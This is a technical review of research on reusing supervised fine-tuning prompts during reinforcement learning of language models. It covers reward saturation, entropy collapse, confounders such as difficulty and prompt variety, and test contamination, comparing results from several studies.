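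This argument isn't conclusive. The new prompts may have been easier than the repeated ones, and there was only one run per condition. The average reward can also hide saturation. The SFT model might have translated most of the prompts it was trained on perfectly every time and made the same mistake in all eight rollouts on the rest. The average would then be moderate, but GRPO would have almost nothing to learn from.

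Policy entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, was lower throughout training in the runs with more overlap. The entropy at each token is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Using natural logarithms, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69 nats, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Su and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as a sign that overlap keeps the model close to memorised solutions.

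But the three runs began with identical weights, so any difference in entropy at the very start must come from the prompts. The model is more certain on text it has trained on. This supports part of the saturation account, since it suggests that rollouts on repeated prompts are more alike. The entropy difference doesn't show that the 100% run made the model less varied on other problems, and the test results suggest that it didn't, since that model's pass@8 scores were within about a point of the SFT-only model's.

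The gradient norms fit the account less well. For pass/fail rewards, Aphale and Liu prove that the expected squared norm of the reward gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Raising the success rate p from 0.5 to 0.98 lowers the resulting limit on the norm by a factor of 3.6. If saturation were strong, the 100% run should have had visibly smaller gradients than the others, but Su and colleagues describe the gradient norms as broadly similar.

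Saturated prompts could still produce gradients. The total gradient also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a small bonus for entropy. If training did not subtract the group mean, saturated prompts would produce gradients of normal size that contain little information. That would fit the results quite well, since the 100% run moved about as far from its starting point as the other runs without getting better.

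### The missing measurement

Su and colleagues do not report how much reward the SFT model earned on its own training prompts before RL began. The saturation account is about this quantity, and measuring it would take little compute compared with another training run. One could take 500 prompts from the SFT data and 500 new ones from the same sources, sample eight rollouts for each from the public SFT-only checkpoint, and score them with the experiment's reward function. The standard error of each average would be at most about 0.02.

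The spread of rewards within each group matters as much as the average. If rewards on the repeated prompts are close to 1 with little spread, and clearly lower and more varied on the new prompts, saturation is a good explanation. If the averages are similar but the rollouts on repeated prompts hardly differ, the problem is that SFT has made the model repeat itself, whether or not its answers are right. If the repeated prompts show as much spread as the new ones, GRPO had plenty to learn from, and something else must explain the flat scores.

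### New prompts as extra variety

Su and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation that doesn't involve saturation, which is that new prompts expose the model to more kinds of problem. Over the two stages, the model trained on about 36,000 distinct prompts at 0% overlap, 31,200 at 30% and 20,000 at 100%. At 100% overlap, the model saw the same number of distinct prompts as with SFT alone, and its test scores were roughly the same too.

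This explanation fits the order of the results but is incomplete. The SFT-only model translated many Gaokao problems correctly in some attempts but not in others. RL can make a model more reliable at things it sometimes gets right, and it isn't obvious why that would require new problems. If the repeated prompts had produced groups with both good and bad rollouts, one would expect at least some gain in reliability. A shortage of variety could still be the reason if what the model learned on familiar prompts was too specific to carry over to others.

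Shortening SFT from two epochs to one would help separate the two explanations, because the model would fit its training prompts less closely while the number of distinct prompts stayed the same. If saturation is the cause, RL on repeated prompts should then start to help. If the cause is the number of distinct prompts, the disadvantage of full overlap should stay about the same.

Related evidence on variety within SFT is mixed. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) compared one epoch on a set of examples with two epochs on half as many, for the same amount of training. In most of its experiments, the smaller, repeated set gave better results both after SFT and after the RL that followed. But in one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SFT on more diverse data without repeats scored about 5 points lower after SFT and about 6 points higher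 after RL. These comparisons concern repeats within SFT, whereas the overlap experiment concerns repeats between SFT and RL.

### What longer SFT does to later RL

Several other experiments show that the state in which SFT leaves a model affects how much RL can improve it, but they bear only indirectly on overlap. The three runs in the overlap experiment shared one SFT checkpoint, and RL on new prompts improved it a lot, so whatever went wrong at 100% overlap must have to do with the particular prompts.

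Aphale and Liu varied only the length of SFT. They trained two programming models on 5,000 problems with worked solutions, saved checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, and ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, with three random seeds. A rollout earned reward only if its code passed all the tests. The RL set had about 1,100 other problems. They had removed any that were too similar to the SFT problems, so no run had SFT–RL overlap.

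The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 40 held-out problems. The "peak" column comes from quick checks during RL, with 20 samples per problem, and the last column comes from an evaluation with 128 samples.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% → 59.7% |
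| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% → 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% → 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% → 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% → 55.3% |

Of the five checkpoints, the one with the best pass@1 before RL had the worst result afterwards. Choosing a starting point for RL by SFT score, as is common, would have selected that checkpoint.

The extent of the damage is less clear. In the quick checks, the models with the shortest and longest SFT differ by 32.5 points after RL. In the larger evaluation they differ by only 4.4 points, and RL lowered pass@10 in every row. The two evaluations are hard to reconcile, since the 5.8-epoch model finished at 55.3%, above its supposed peak of 48.1%.

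Aphale and Liu attribute the decline to entropy collapse. SFT makes the model's outputs less varied, so the eight rollouts for a prompt become nearly identical and receive the same reward, which leaves no reward differences for GRPO to learn from. In one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, pass@1 had fallen to 2% by step 200. At that success rate, 85% of groups of eight contain only failures.

This is at the opposite end of the table of mixed groups from reward saturation, where all the rollouts succeed. Uniform groups explain why a model stops improving, but they are a weaker explanation for why it gets worse, since a zero gradient should leave it unchanged. Aphale and Liu attribute the further decline to leftover momentum in the optimiser and to weight decay, which gradually shrinks the model's parameters.

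Low entropy doesn't always do harm, either. In the other model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.19 nats between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs of SFT, yet RL slightly raised the pass@10 of all four checkpoints tested, to between 84% and 88%. It started with a pass@1 of 35% to 41%, so it had more successes to learn from.

Artificially raising entropy can even make the results of RL worse. Aphale and Liu applied label smoothing to the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint. Label smoothing trains the model to give a little probability to every token in its vocabulary. The checkpoint's pass@1 before RL rose to 60%, but its peak pass@10 during RL was only 21%, the lowest of all the runs. They argue that label smoothing spread probability to arbitrary tokens rather than to other plausible solutions. They tried this with only one seed.

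Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, had more success with a form of SFT that adds variety mainly where the model is already undecided. Entropy was 0.43 nats after this SFT and 0.31 after ordinary SFT, and RL then raised the average score on maths tests by 7.7 points instead of 5.2. In both cases they used the same 46,000 problems for SFT and RL, so overlap was always complete.

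### Worked solutions to problems the model cannot solve

Qu and colleagues studied problems for which RL has almost no successes to start from. They collected maths problems that their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all of 128 attempts, and compared several ways of using written solutions to them. The scores are for the training problems themselves:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
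| None (original model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| RL on the hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| SFT on full written solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the start of a solution, completed by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| RL with the start of a solution in half of the prompts | 15.5% | 42.5% |

Qu and colleagues describe the two SFT methods as SFT followed by RL, but their discussion suggests that the scores may be from before the RL stage. In a separate experiment, they ran RL after the milder form of SFT. Entropy collapsed and stayed low, and the model solved fewer of the hard problems than it did with their own method (the last row of the table).

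That method gives the model the opening of a written solution as a hint and lets it work out the rest, but never trains it to reproduce the hint. So information about the problems used in RL helped when it was part of the prompt and did harm when it was the target of SFT. This means familiarity with a problem doesn't necessarily stop RL from learning from it, and how SFT changes the model's answers may matter more.

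SFT and RL appear to use the same hard problems in these runs, and Qu and colleagues did not try SFT on one set and RL on another. Any harm from SFT could therefore come from repeating the prompts or from the written solutions, whose style is very different from the model's own reasoning.

Qu and colleagues also found that easier problems can interfere with learning harder ones during RL. When they added 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, pass@1 on the hard problems fell from 13.6% to 8.2%, and with 1,000 such problems it fell to 2.2%. Prompts that SFT has made easier might similarly slow learning on the new prompts in a partly overlapping set. But the easier problems raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 49.6% to 57.2% with 256 problems and 61.9% with 1,000, so this interference doesn't necessarily lower held-out test scores.

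### Predicting the gain from RL

If a high score after SFT doesn't guarantee a good result after RL, developers need another way to choose a checkpoint. Kang and colleagues looked for one by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the number and choice of SFT examples and the number of SFT epochs, then ran three epochs of GRPO at least four times for each recipe and kept the best result. They averaged scores over seven maths tests.

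Kang and colleagues compared three predictors of a model's score after RL: its pass@1 after SFT, its pass@64 after SFT, and its loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when the model overfits. Spearman's rank correlation, in the table below, is 1 if a predictor puts the models in exactly the order of their scores after RL. R² is the share of the variation in those scores that the predictor accounts for, measured on models they had not used to fit it.

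| What varied in SFT, and model | Measure | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and epochs, Llama 3 8B | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | R² | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Examples and epochs, Mistral NeMo 12B | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | R² | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples, Llama 3 8B | Rank correlation | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| | R² | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
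| Choice of examples, Mistral NeMo 12B | Rank correlation | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |
| | R² | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

(Held-out loss is not comparable between models trained on different kinds of examples.)

Pass@1 after SFT is a decent guide to the order, but the other two are better. Pass@64 probably predicts well because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Of two models with the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@64 will usually have more mixed groups and more to gain. *PriFT* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared forms of SFT. The checkpoint from one form, called DFT, was better than the one from ordinary SFT but gained less from RL, especially in pass@16.

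Pass@64 doesn't always predict how well a model does after RL. In Aphale and Liu's experiment with the Qwen model, it was between 90% and 93% for all five lengths of SFT, although the results after RL differed. With Qwen3-4B, Kang and colleagues found that SFT could substantially raise the score before RL while the score after RL stayed the same or fell.

Kang and colleagues did not vary the overlap between SFT and RL prompts, and their description of the training data does not give the number of prompts the two stages shared. Their predictors also come from tests and held-out examples, which measure how a model behaves on problems it has not trained on. A checkpoint could do well on both and still produce eight nearly identical rollouts for every prompt in its SFT data.

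## Cases in which RL on the SFT prompts still raised scores

GRPO can improve a model even when all the RL prompts come from the SFT data, as they did in the paper that introduced it. Su and colleagues conclude from their experiment that GRPO needs prompts from outside the SFT data to bring any meaningful benefit, but this is wrong as a general rule. Another 2024 study also reused only SFT prompts, with a different RL algorithm, and its model improved too. Both studies are clear cases of full reuse, though their models are weak by current standards and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

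### The first use of GRPO

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages and then ran SFT on 776,000 worked examples in English and Chinese. For RL, they took about 144,000 English questions from the SFT data, all related to GSM8K or to MATH, a set of competition problems. (The GSM8K and MATH training sets together have only about 15,000 questions, so most of the 144,000 were probably variants.) They left out the other SFT questions to see how RL would affect tests for which it had no training data.

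The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a separate reward model scored them. Accuracy rose on all four tests, in per cent:

| Test | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6 | 88.8 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the gain of 5.3 points is almost four standard errors, even without pairing.

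Shao and colleagues also found that RL raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. Majority voting takes the most common of several sampled answers as the model's answer, while pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct. Suppose that before RL, three of eight rollouts on the clips problem give the correct answer, 72, while four answer 24 and one answers 144. The majority vote is 24, which is wrong. If five rollouts answer 72 after RL, the vote is right, but pass@8 counts the problem as solved both before and after.

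DeepSeekMath suggests that pass@k may have stayed flat because its RL used only questions from the SFT stage and a simple sampling method. The paper lists RL on questions unlike the SFT data, together with more advanced sampling, as future work.

A flat pass@k is weak evidence that reusing the SFT prompts limited the model, because RL on new prompts can give a similar result, as it did on Gaokao-Formal in the Lean experiment. On PutnamBench, though, new prompts clearly raised pass@8 as well.

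The DeepSeekMath result shows that RL can make a model more reliable without new problems, which did not happen in the Lean experiment at full overlap. Shao and colleagues also compared several training methods on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, again using SFT questions. Training on correct answers from the current model at first worked about as well as training on correct answers from the original SFT model, and later worked clearly better. GRPO, which also learns from bad answers, did better still. The SFT questions therefore kept producing useful training data as the model changed.

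### Three hundred epochs on the same questions

*REFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO compares a rollout's reward with a prediction it learns to make during training, rather than with the rewards of other rollouts for the same prompt.

The GSM8K training set had about 7,400 questions, usually with one solution each. GPT-3.5 had written the solutions in two formats, as ordinary reasoning and as short Python programs. The model was trained for two epochs of SFT, called the warm-up, and then for 300 epochs of RL on the same questions, with one new rollout per question in each epoch. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong number earned 0.1, and an answer without a number earned 0.

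After RL, CodeLLAMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 53.3% on the GSM8K test with written reasoning, against 43.6% for SFT alone. With programs, it scored 75.3% against 63.7%. The SFT-alone scores come from the best checkpoint in 40 epochs of SFT, whereas RL started from a model trained for two epochs. That starting model was probably less accurate than the best checkpoint, so RL itself probably added more than the 9.7 and 11.6 points between these scores.

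Luong and colleagues made twelve such comparisons, with two models, three datasets and both formats. RL was ahead by 3.8 to 11.6 points in eleven. The exception was a multiple-choice dataset on which the Galactica model gained only 0.1 points with written reasoning. They attribute this to rewards for bad reasoning. In one example, a model calculated the area of a rhombus as 172 instead of 198 but still picked the right letter. When they removed the answer options and asked for the number, RL was 5.2 points ahead.

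They also started RL from SFT checkpoints after warm-ups of different lengths, such as three epochs, and followed each run up to epoch 60. In every run, accuracy fell from the end of the warm-up until around epoch 8. They think this happened because the part of the model that predicts rewards started from random values and took a few epochs to adjust. By epoch 30, SFT alone had levelled off, while all the RL runs were still improving. Every RL run beat SFT by a wide margin, and no warm-up length was clearly the best.

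If practice on the written solutions stopped RL from working, the runs with longer warm-ups should have gained less. The results for very small models also suggest that such practice does not stop RL from working. Codeparrot-small had 40 epochs of SFT before RL on the same questions, and its GSM8K accuracy was still 3.0 points higher than with SFT alone (16.8% against 13.8%). But that difference is only about two standard errors, and a model this weak may still fail many of its training questions after 40 epochs.

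Some of RL's gain came from seeing more than one solution per question. Luong and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per question from the warm-up model, kept up to ten different correct ones, and ran SFT on these together with the originals. This raised CodeLLAMA's accuracy from 63.7% to 68.0% when it answered with programs, which is 4.3 of the 11.6 points that RL gained. When it answered with written reasoning, the extra solutions added only 1.5 of the 9.7 points that RL gained. The researchers think the wrong answers, which only RL uses, account for much of the rest.

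At epoch 40 of the program runs, test accuracy was still rising even though the average reward on the training questions was already between 0.8 and 0.9. An average that high can still leave enough failures for the model to learn from.

### A recent case from computer vision

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a paper about a model that outlines objects in crowded images, used exactly the same data for SFT and for RL with GRPO. It ran one epoch of SFT to check whether the data alone explained its results. After SFT, the model outlined the same objects more often, and the number of outlines per image rose from 182 to 248. Scores improved on the most crowded images but got worse on levels 1 and 2 of the test. GRPO then raised the scores at all levels and removed the repetition entirely.

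SFT had left this model with an obvious fault, repetition, that RL could correct. RL from the original model, without SFT on the data, also fixed the repetition. This comparison differs from one between new and repeated prompts because it also removes the SFT stage.

### Why full reuse worked in some studies and not in another

The two 2024 studies differ from the Lean experiment in nearly everything that could matter:

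| | Shao and colleagues | Luong and colleagues, CodeLLAMA on GSM8K | Su and colleagues, 100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT epochs | Not stated (500 steps) | 2 | 2 |
| RL epochs | Not stated | 300 | 1 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 64 each time | 1 per epoch, about 300 in all | 8 |
| Valid answers per prompt | Any solution with the right final answer | Any solution with the right final answer | Any translation that means the same as the reference |
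| Reward | Score from a trained reward model | 1, 0.1 or 0, by final answer | 0 if it fails to compile, otherwise 0 to 1 from a judge |
| RL algorithm | GRPO | PPO | GRPO |
| Metric | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of one answer | Semantic pass@1 |
| Compared with | Model before RL | Best of 40 SFT epochs | Model before RL |
| Difference in points | +5.3 and +4.9 | +9.7 and +11.6 | −0.4 and +0.4 |

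The number of SFT epochs is unlikely to explain the difference, since CodeLLAMA and the Lean model were both trained for two. The metric is also unlikely to matter much, because all three studies measured how often a single answer succeeds, and the Lean model's compile rate barely changed either.

The amount of RL could matter a great deal. The Lean model produced about 128,000 rollouts during RL, CodeLLAMA about 2.2 million, and DeepSeekMath about 9.2 million if it went through its questions once. Too little training can't be the full explanation, because the same 128,000 rollouts produced a large gain when the prompts were new. But if the model learns more slowly from familiar prompts, one epoch may have been too short to show a gain. In the PPO runs, accuracy was still falling after one epoch, so stopping there would have made RL look harmful. GRPO should not have that particular delay,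 because it has no reward predictor to train. The simplest test would be to continue the 100% run for another ten or twenty epochs.

The tasks also differ in how much the model can still learn after SFT. In a maths solution, the model can go wrong at any of several steps, and the reward depends only on the final number. After SFT on one solution per question, the model can still discover many other ways to reach the answer. The Lean model writes its translation without reasoning first, and the judge compares the whole statement with the reference. Many correct translations exist, but they may differ mostly in wording, so finding another one may teach the model less.

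Rewards may also explain some of these gains. Shao and colleagues used GRPO's original formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and their reward model was unlikely to give 64 answers exactly the same score. Training would therefore have received a signal even on questions the model always solved, although it's unclear how useful that signal was. Su and colleagues switched reward normalisation off, so prompts whose answers received nearly equal rewards may have had little effect. This explanation can't account for the PPO result, which relied on simple rewards for the final answer.

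Another possibility is that RL on familiar prompts helps mainly on test problems that closely resemble them. GSM8K's training and test questions come from the same collection, whereas the Lean tests use exam and competition problems that may be less like the training data. DeepSeekMath's gains on Chinese tests are some evidence against this, since its RL data was in English, but the Chinese problems may be similar in content.

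No experiment has isolated any of these differences. The older studies show that RL can still help with full prompt reuse, while the Lean result, from a single run, suggests that it sometimes may not. It is hard to predict the outcome for a new task from three studies that differ this much.

### Preference tuning on used and unused prompts

Neither of the 2024 studies ran RL on new prompts for comparison. CodeLLAMA's gain of 11.6 points with programs might have been larger with another 7,400 questions, or it might have been the same. These results are therefore not evidence that reused prompts are as good as new ones. They also come from a setting where data is scarce. Splitting 7,400 questions evenly between SFT and RL would leave about 3,700 for each stage, and neither study tested whether that would be better than using all of them in both stages.

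When Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3, they tested prompt reuse in preference tuning rather than RL. They compared 100,000 prompts from the SFT data with unused prompts from the same datasets. The unused prompts gave slightly better average results, but the best mix combined both kinds. In the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model, at least 133,562 of the 271,409 preference pairs (49%) have prompts from the SFT data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figure is at least 40%.

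Another of their comparisons had the opposite result. A mix containing reused prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, had an average score of 62.27, and adding unused WildChat prompts lowered it to 61.55. But their results appear to list the first mix twice, with scores of 62.27 and 61.25, so the 0.7-point drop may well be noise.

A small penalty for reusing SFT prompts in preference tuning doesn't imply a small one in online RL. Lambert and colleagues collected responses to each prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate them. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the best-rated response more likely relative to a worse one. The model being tuned generates no responses during this training. Every pair contains a better and a worse response, however well the model already handles the prompt, so reward saturation can't remove the contrast as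 it can in GRPO.

Repeating prompts within preference tuning didn't help much either. Lambert and colleagues expanded a set of 64,000 prompts to 383,000 pairs by combining the existing responses in new ways. On average, training on the larger set worked about as well as training on the original.

### Overlap in recent training reports

Some developers now explicitly avoid reusing SFT prompts in RL. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an RL stage that excluded prompts used in the earlier SFT stage, which it calls the cold start. The RL prompts also had to be learnable for the model, as hard as possible, and drawn from a broad range of topics. Only 3,995 prompts met all four conditions. Over 170 steps of RL on these prompts, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

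*VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, draws its SFT and RL prompts from the same pool but allows no shared queries. It then samples eight rollouts per prompt from the SFT model and keeps prompts with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.8, or one to six successes out of eight. These two reports show that some teams consider overlap worth avoiding, but neither reports a comparison with reused prompts, so they are not evidence that avoiding it helped.

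In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used software-engineering tasks from SWE-Gym and R2E-Subset in both SFT and RL, but they don't say how many tasks appeared in both. Before RL, they had an intermediate version of the model attempt each task 16 times, then removed the tasks it solved every time and 90% of those it never solved.

For competitive programming, Yang and colleagues filtered with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and dropped every prompt that it solved in all eight attempts, which left only about 3,500. GPT-OSS-120B had also written the SFT solutions for programming problems, so this filter removed the prompts on which the teacher was most reliable. Yang and colleagues' own model might still have solved some of the remaining prompts every time.

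Filtering prompts by the SFT model's success rate removes saturated prompts, whether they are new or reused. If saturation made RL ineffective in the Lean experiment, running RL only on the reused prompts the SFT model still sometimes gets wrong should restore some of the benefit, provided enough of them are left.

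## Matching difficulty, source and quantity of data across overlap conditions

Varying SFT–RL overlap means changing which prompts RL uses, and the reused prompts may also be easier than the new ones, come from different sources or cover fewer kinds of problem. Any such difference is a confounder, a factor that changes along with overlap and could itself explain the results. In the Lean experiment, Su and colleagues kept the sources the same but did not measure difficulty, and the number of distinct prompts fell as overlap rose.

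### Easier prompts can look like an overlap effect

Suppose a team runs SFT on 5,000 textbook problems because they are the only ones for which it has worked solutions. It then runs GRPO twice from the resulting model, once on the same 5,000 problems and once on 5,000 new competition problems. Suppose also that reusing problems has no effect in itself. After SFT, the model solves textbook problems in 95% of attempts, whether or not it has trained on them, and competition problems in 50%.

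With eight rollouts per prompt, 34% of the groups for textbook problems contain both successes and failures, compared with 99% for competition problems. If every 500 of these mixed groups raise the test score by one point, RL adds 3.4 points with the reused textbook problems and 9.9 with the new competition problems. The team would conclude that reuse had reduced the gain by 6.5 points, when the whole difference came from difficulty. A third run, on 5,000 textbook problems that SFT had not used, would also add only 3.4 points, showing that reuse had no effect.

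The error can also go the other way. If the model solved the competition problems in only 1% of its attempts, 8% of the groups for those problems would be mixed. RL on the new prompts would add 0.8 points, and reusing prompts would look like an advantage.

Sensible decisions about data can create such differences. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps its SFT and RL data separate. The pipeline puts a larger share of a subset into SFT when attempts to generate valid reasoning for that subset fail more often. An added condition that reused the SFT prompts in RL would therefore draw disproportionately on the subsets with many failures, which may well be harder.

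*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026), a Stanford course project, trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate mathematics into Lean. The source collection rates problems from 1 to 10 for difficulty. SFT used every problem at levels 8 to 10, so the RL prompts, which exclude all SFT data, stop at level 7. By the project's figures, at least 11% of the SFT data comes from those three hardest levels. A reuse condition drawn at random from the SFT data would therefore be harder than the new prompts.

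### What the Lean experiment held equal

| Factor | Runs with 0%, 30% and 100% overlap |
|---|---|
| Model at the start of RL | Same SFT checkpoint |
| RL settings, number of rollouts, instructions | Same |
| Sources of prompts | Same four collections |
| Difficulty of prompts | Assumed similar, not measured |
| Distinct prompts over both stages | 36,000, 31,200 and 20,000 |
| Test questions in the training data | No removal reported |

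Keeping the sources the same matters because the four collections are quite different. For example, HERALD's statements come from Lean's mathematical library, while NuminaMath consists of competition problems. Su and colleagues also included the answer in prompts that ask for a value. Without the answer, a model translating a problem that asks for the sum of the series k²/2ᵏ would first have to work out that the sum is 6, which would make such prompts far harder than the rest.

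Difficulty was expected to be similar across conditions because the conditions draw on the same sources, which are of comparable quality. Quality was measured as the share of 500 sampled Lean statements that compile, which ranges from 86.6% for HERALD to 93.0% for Leanabell-Prover. But this measures the quality of the reference translations, and a prompt with a perfect reference can be easy or hard to translate.

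Random sampling would be a better reason to expect equal difficulty. Even if the model's success rate varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is large, the average success rates of two random samples of 16,000 prompts would typically differ by less than half a percentage point. But Su and colleagues don't say exactly how they sampled. For instance, they balanced the NuminaMath part of the SFT data by topic but don't say whether they did the same for the new RL prompts.

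Difficulty probably explains little of their result. RL on the reused prompts lost nearly all of its benefit. For difficulty to explain that, those prompts would have to be almost useless for RL even if the model had not already seen them in SFT, which is unlikely when both sets of prompts come from the same collections.

### Overlap and the number of distinct prompts

The number of distinct prompts is a more serious problem. If S is the number of SFT prompts, R the number of RL prompts and o the overlap, the number of distinct prompts over both stages is

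D = S + (1 − o) × R

With S = 20,000 and R = 16,000, this gives the three totals in the table above, and D falls by 160 for every percentage point of overlap. Because overlap determines D when S and R are fixed, no statistical analysis of these three runs can separate the effect of overlap from the effect of D. Adding runs at other levels of overlap would not help unless the experimenter also changed S or R.

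The variety of training data may matter even when the amount of training stays the same. Hou and colleagues compared SFT on eight answers per prompt with SFT on a half, a quarter or an eighth of those answers, trained for two, four or eight epochs respectively to keep computation constant. Scores on general reasoning tests were lower with the reduced sets. The experiment varied the number of distinct answers, not prompts, and had no RL stage after SFT, so it makes the variety explanation for the Lean result more plausible but does not test it.

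Whether this confounder matters depends on the decision a team faces. A team with 36,000 suitable prompts would get the combined effect of less overlap and more distinct prompts, which is what the Lean experiment measured. A team with only 20,000 can use all of them in SFT and reuse most in RL, or give 10,000 to each stage. Splitting them would add no variety and would halve the number of worked examples for SFT.

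### Test-like problems among the new prompts

Su and colleagues don't report removing Gaokao-Formal or PutnamBench questions from their training data. Since the three runs share one SFT stage, any test questions in the SFT data affect all of them. But if one prompt in a hundred were a test question or a close variant of one, then at 0% overlap the RL stage would add 160 such prompts that SFT had not used, compared with 112 at 30% and none at 100%. Some of the advantage of new prompts could then come from training on test questions or close variants of them.

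This practice would have to turn about 60 of PutnamBench's 672 problems from always wrong to always right to explain the whole 8.9-point gap between 0% and 100% overlap. On Gaokao-Formal, it would have to do the same for about 53 of 495 problems. That much contamination on two tests at once seems unlikely, but a smaller amount could account for part of the gap. The experiment's duplicate check would not have caught this contamination, because it only looked for identical prompts within the training data.

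Shebzukhov removed training problems that resembled test problems before splitting the data. Of the four training problems most similar to each PutnamBench problem, Shebzukhov dropped any with a word-based similarity score above 0.5, so a fifth close variant would have stayed in. RL on prompts that SFT had not used then raised the average score from 0.422 to 0.561 on PutnamBench and from 0.513 to 0.669 on held-out problems from the training collection.

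These scores measure cycle consistency, not accuracy. A second model translates the Lean statement back into English, and a program measures how close the result is to the original problem. The same score served as the reward in RL. In some cases the second model repeated the original wording, which gave a perfect score however bad the Lean was, and the project included no check that the outputs compiled. The project shows that RL can raise this score without close copies of test questions in its data, but it is weak evidence that the translations improved. It also has no run with reused prompts, so it can't show what overlap does.

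### Measuring difficulty before SFT

To balance difficulty, researchers have to choose a model to measure it with. SFT makes the prompts it trains on easier, which is part of the effect under study, so the SFT checkpoint is a questionable choice even though RL starts from it.

Suppose an experimenter matches the difficulty of reused and new prompts before SFT, when the model succeeds in 40% of its attempts at both. After SFT, it succeeds in 95% of attempts at the reused prompts, which it has practised, and 60% at the new ones. As a result, 34% of the groups for reused prompts are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures, compared with 98% for new prompts. SFT caused that difference, so it belongs in the estimate of the effect of overlap.

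Now suppose that the experimenter balances difficulty using the SFT checkpoint, matching new and reused prompts that both have a 60% pass rate. A reused prompt that the model still often fails after training on it was probably much harder before SFT, perhaps with a 10% pass rate. In both sets, 98% of groups are now mixed. The matching has removed the reward saturation that the comparison was supposed to detect, and the comparison is now between hard reused problems and moderate new ones.

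Matching after SFT still helps test whether reuse matters when success rates are equal. Developers who filter RL prompts by the SFT model's success rate are instead trying to get good training data.

A drawback of using the original model is that it may fail at almost everything. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed all eight attempts at 92% of the PutnamBench problems, so a measurement with eight rollouts would put nearly all of them in the same difficulty band. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, addressed this problem for models that handle images. They first trained the model briefly on 400 randomly chosen examples, which they left out of all later training, and then sampled eight answers to each remaining prompt. The brief training taught the model the task and the answer format without using any of the prompts whose difficulty was being measured.

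Difficulty ratings by people or by another model have the advantage that SFT can't change them, but they may not reflect which problems the trained model gets wrong. In Shebzukhov's project, for example, the SFT models scored about the same at every difficulty level from 1 to 7.

Eight rollouts also give a noisy measurement. A prompt with a true success rate of 90% has a 43% chance of eight successes out of eight, which would make it look solved. If the experimenter assigns prompts to conditions at random within each band, this noise makes the bands less useful but doesn't favour any condition. If the experimenter tries to match two existing sets, the noise can leave a real difference in difficulty between them.

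### Data differences that looked like differences between SFT and RL

Comparisons of SFT with RL have had the same kind of problem. Several studies found that RL generalises better than SFT, but later work showed that changing the SFT data could remove or reverse the advantage. Lu and colleagues dropped the training examples that the model had failed in all eight attempts. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the wording of the instructions. Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many answers as RL had generated.

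The table gives SFT's score minus RL's in percentage points, so a negative number means that RL was better.

| Study and test | Ordinary SFT data | Changed SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model, images unlike the training data | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen model, puzzles with renamed commands | −67 | +22 |
| Hou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, general reasoning | −5.1 | −0.1 |

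In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the examples that the model always failed were only 13.5% of the data. To isolate the effect of difficulty, they also trained on easy, medium and hard examples separately, with equal numbers of examples and training steps. Accuracy on artistic versions of familiar objects rose by 2.1 points after training on the easy examples and 1.4 after the medium ones, and fell by 14.1 points after the hard ones. A fairly small difference in the mix of difficulties can therefore matter as much as the choice of training method. (Some of the hard examples may just have had wrong or ambiguous labels.)

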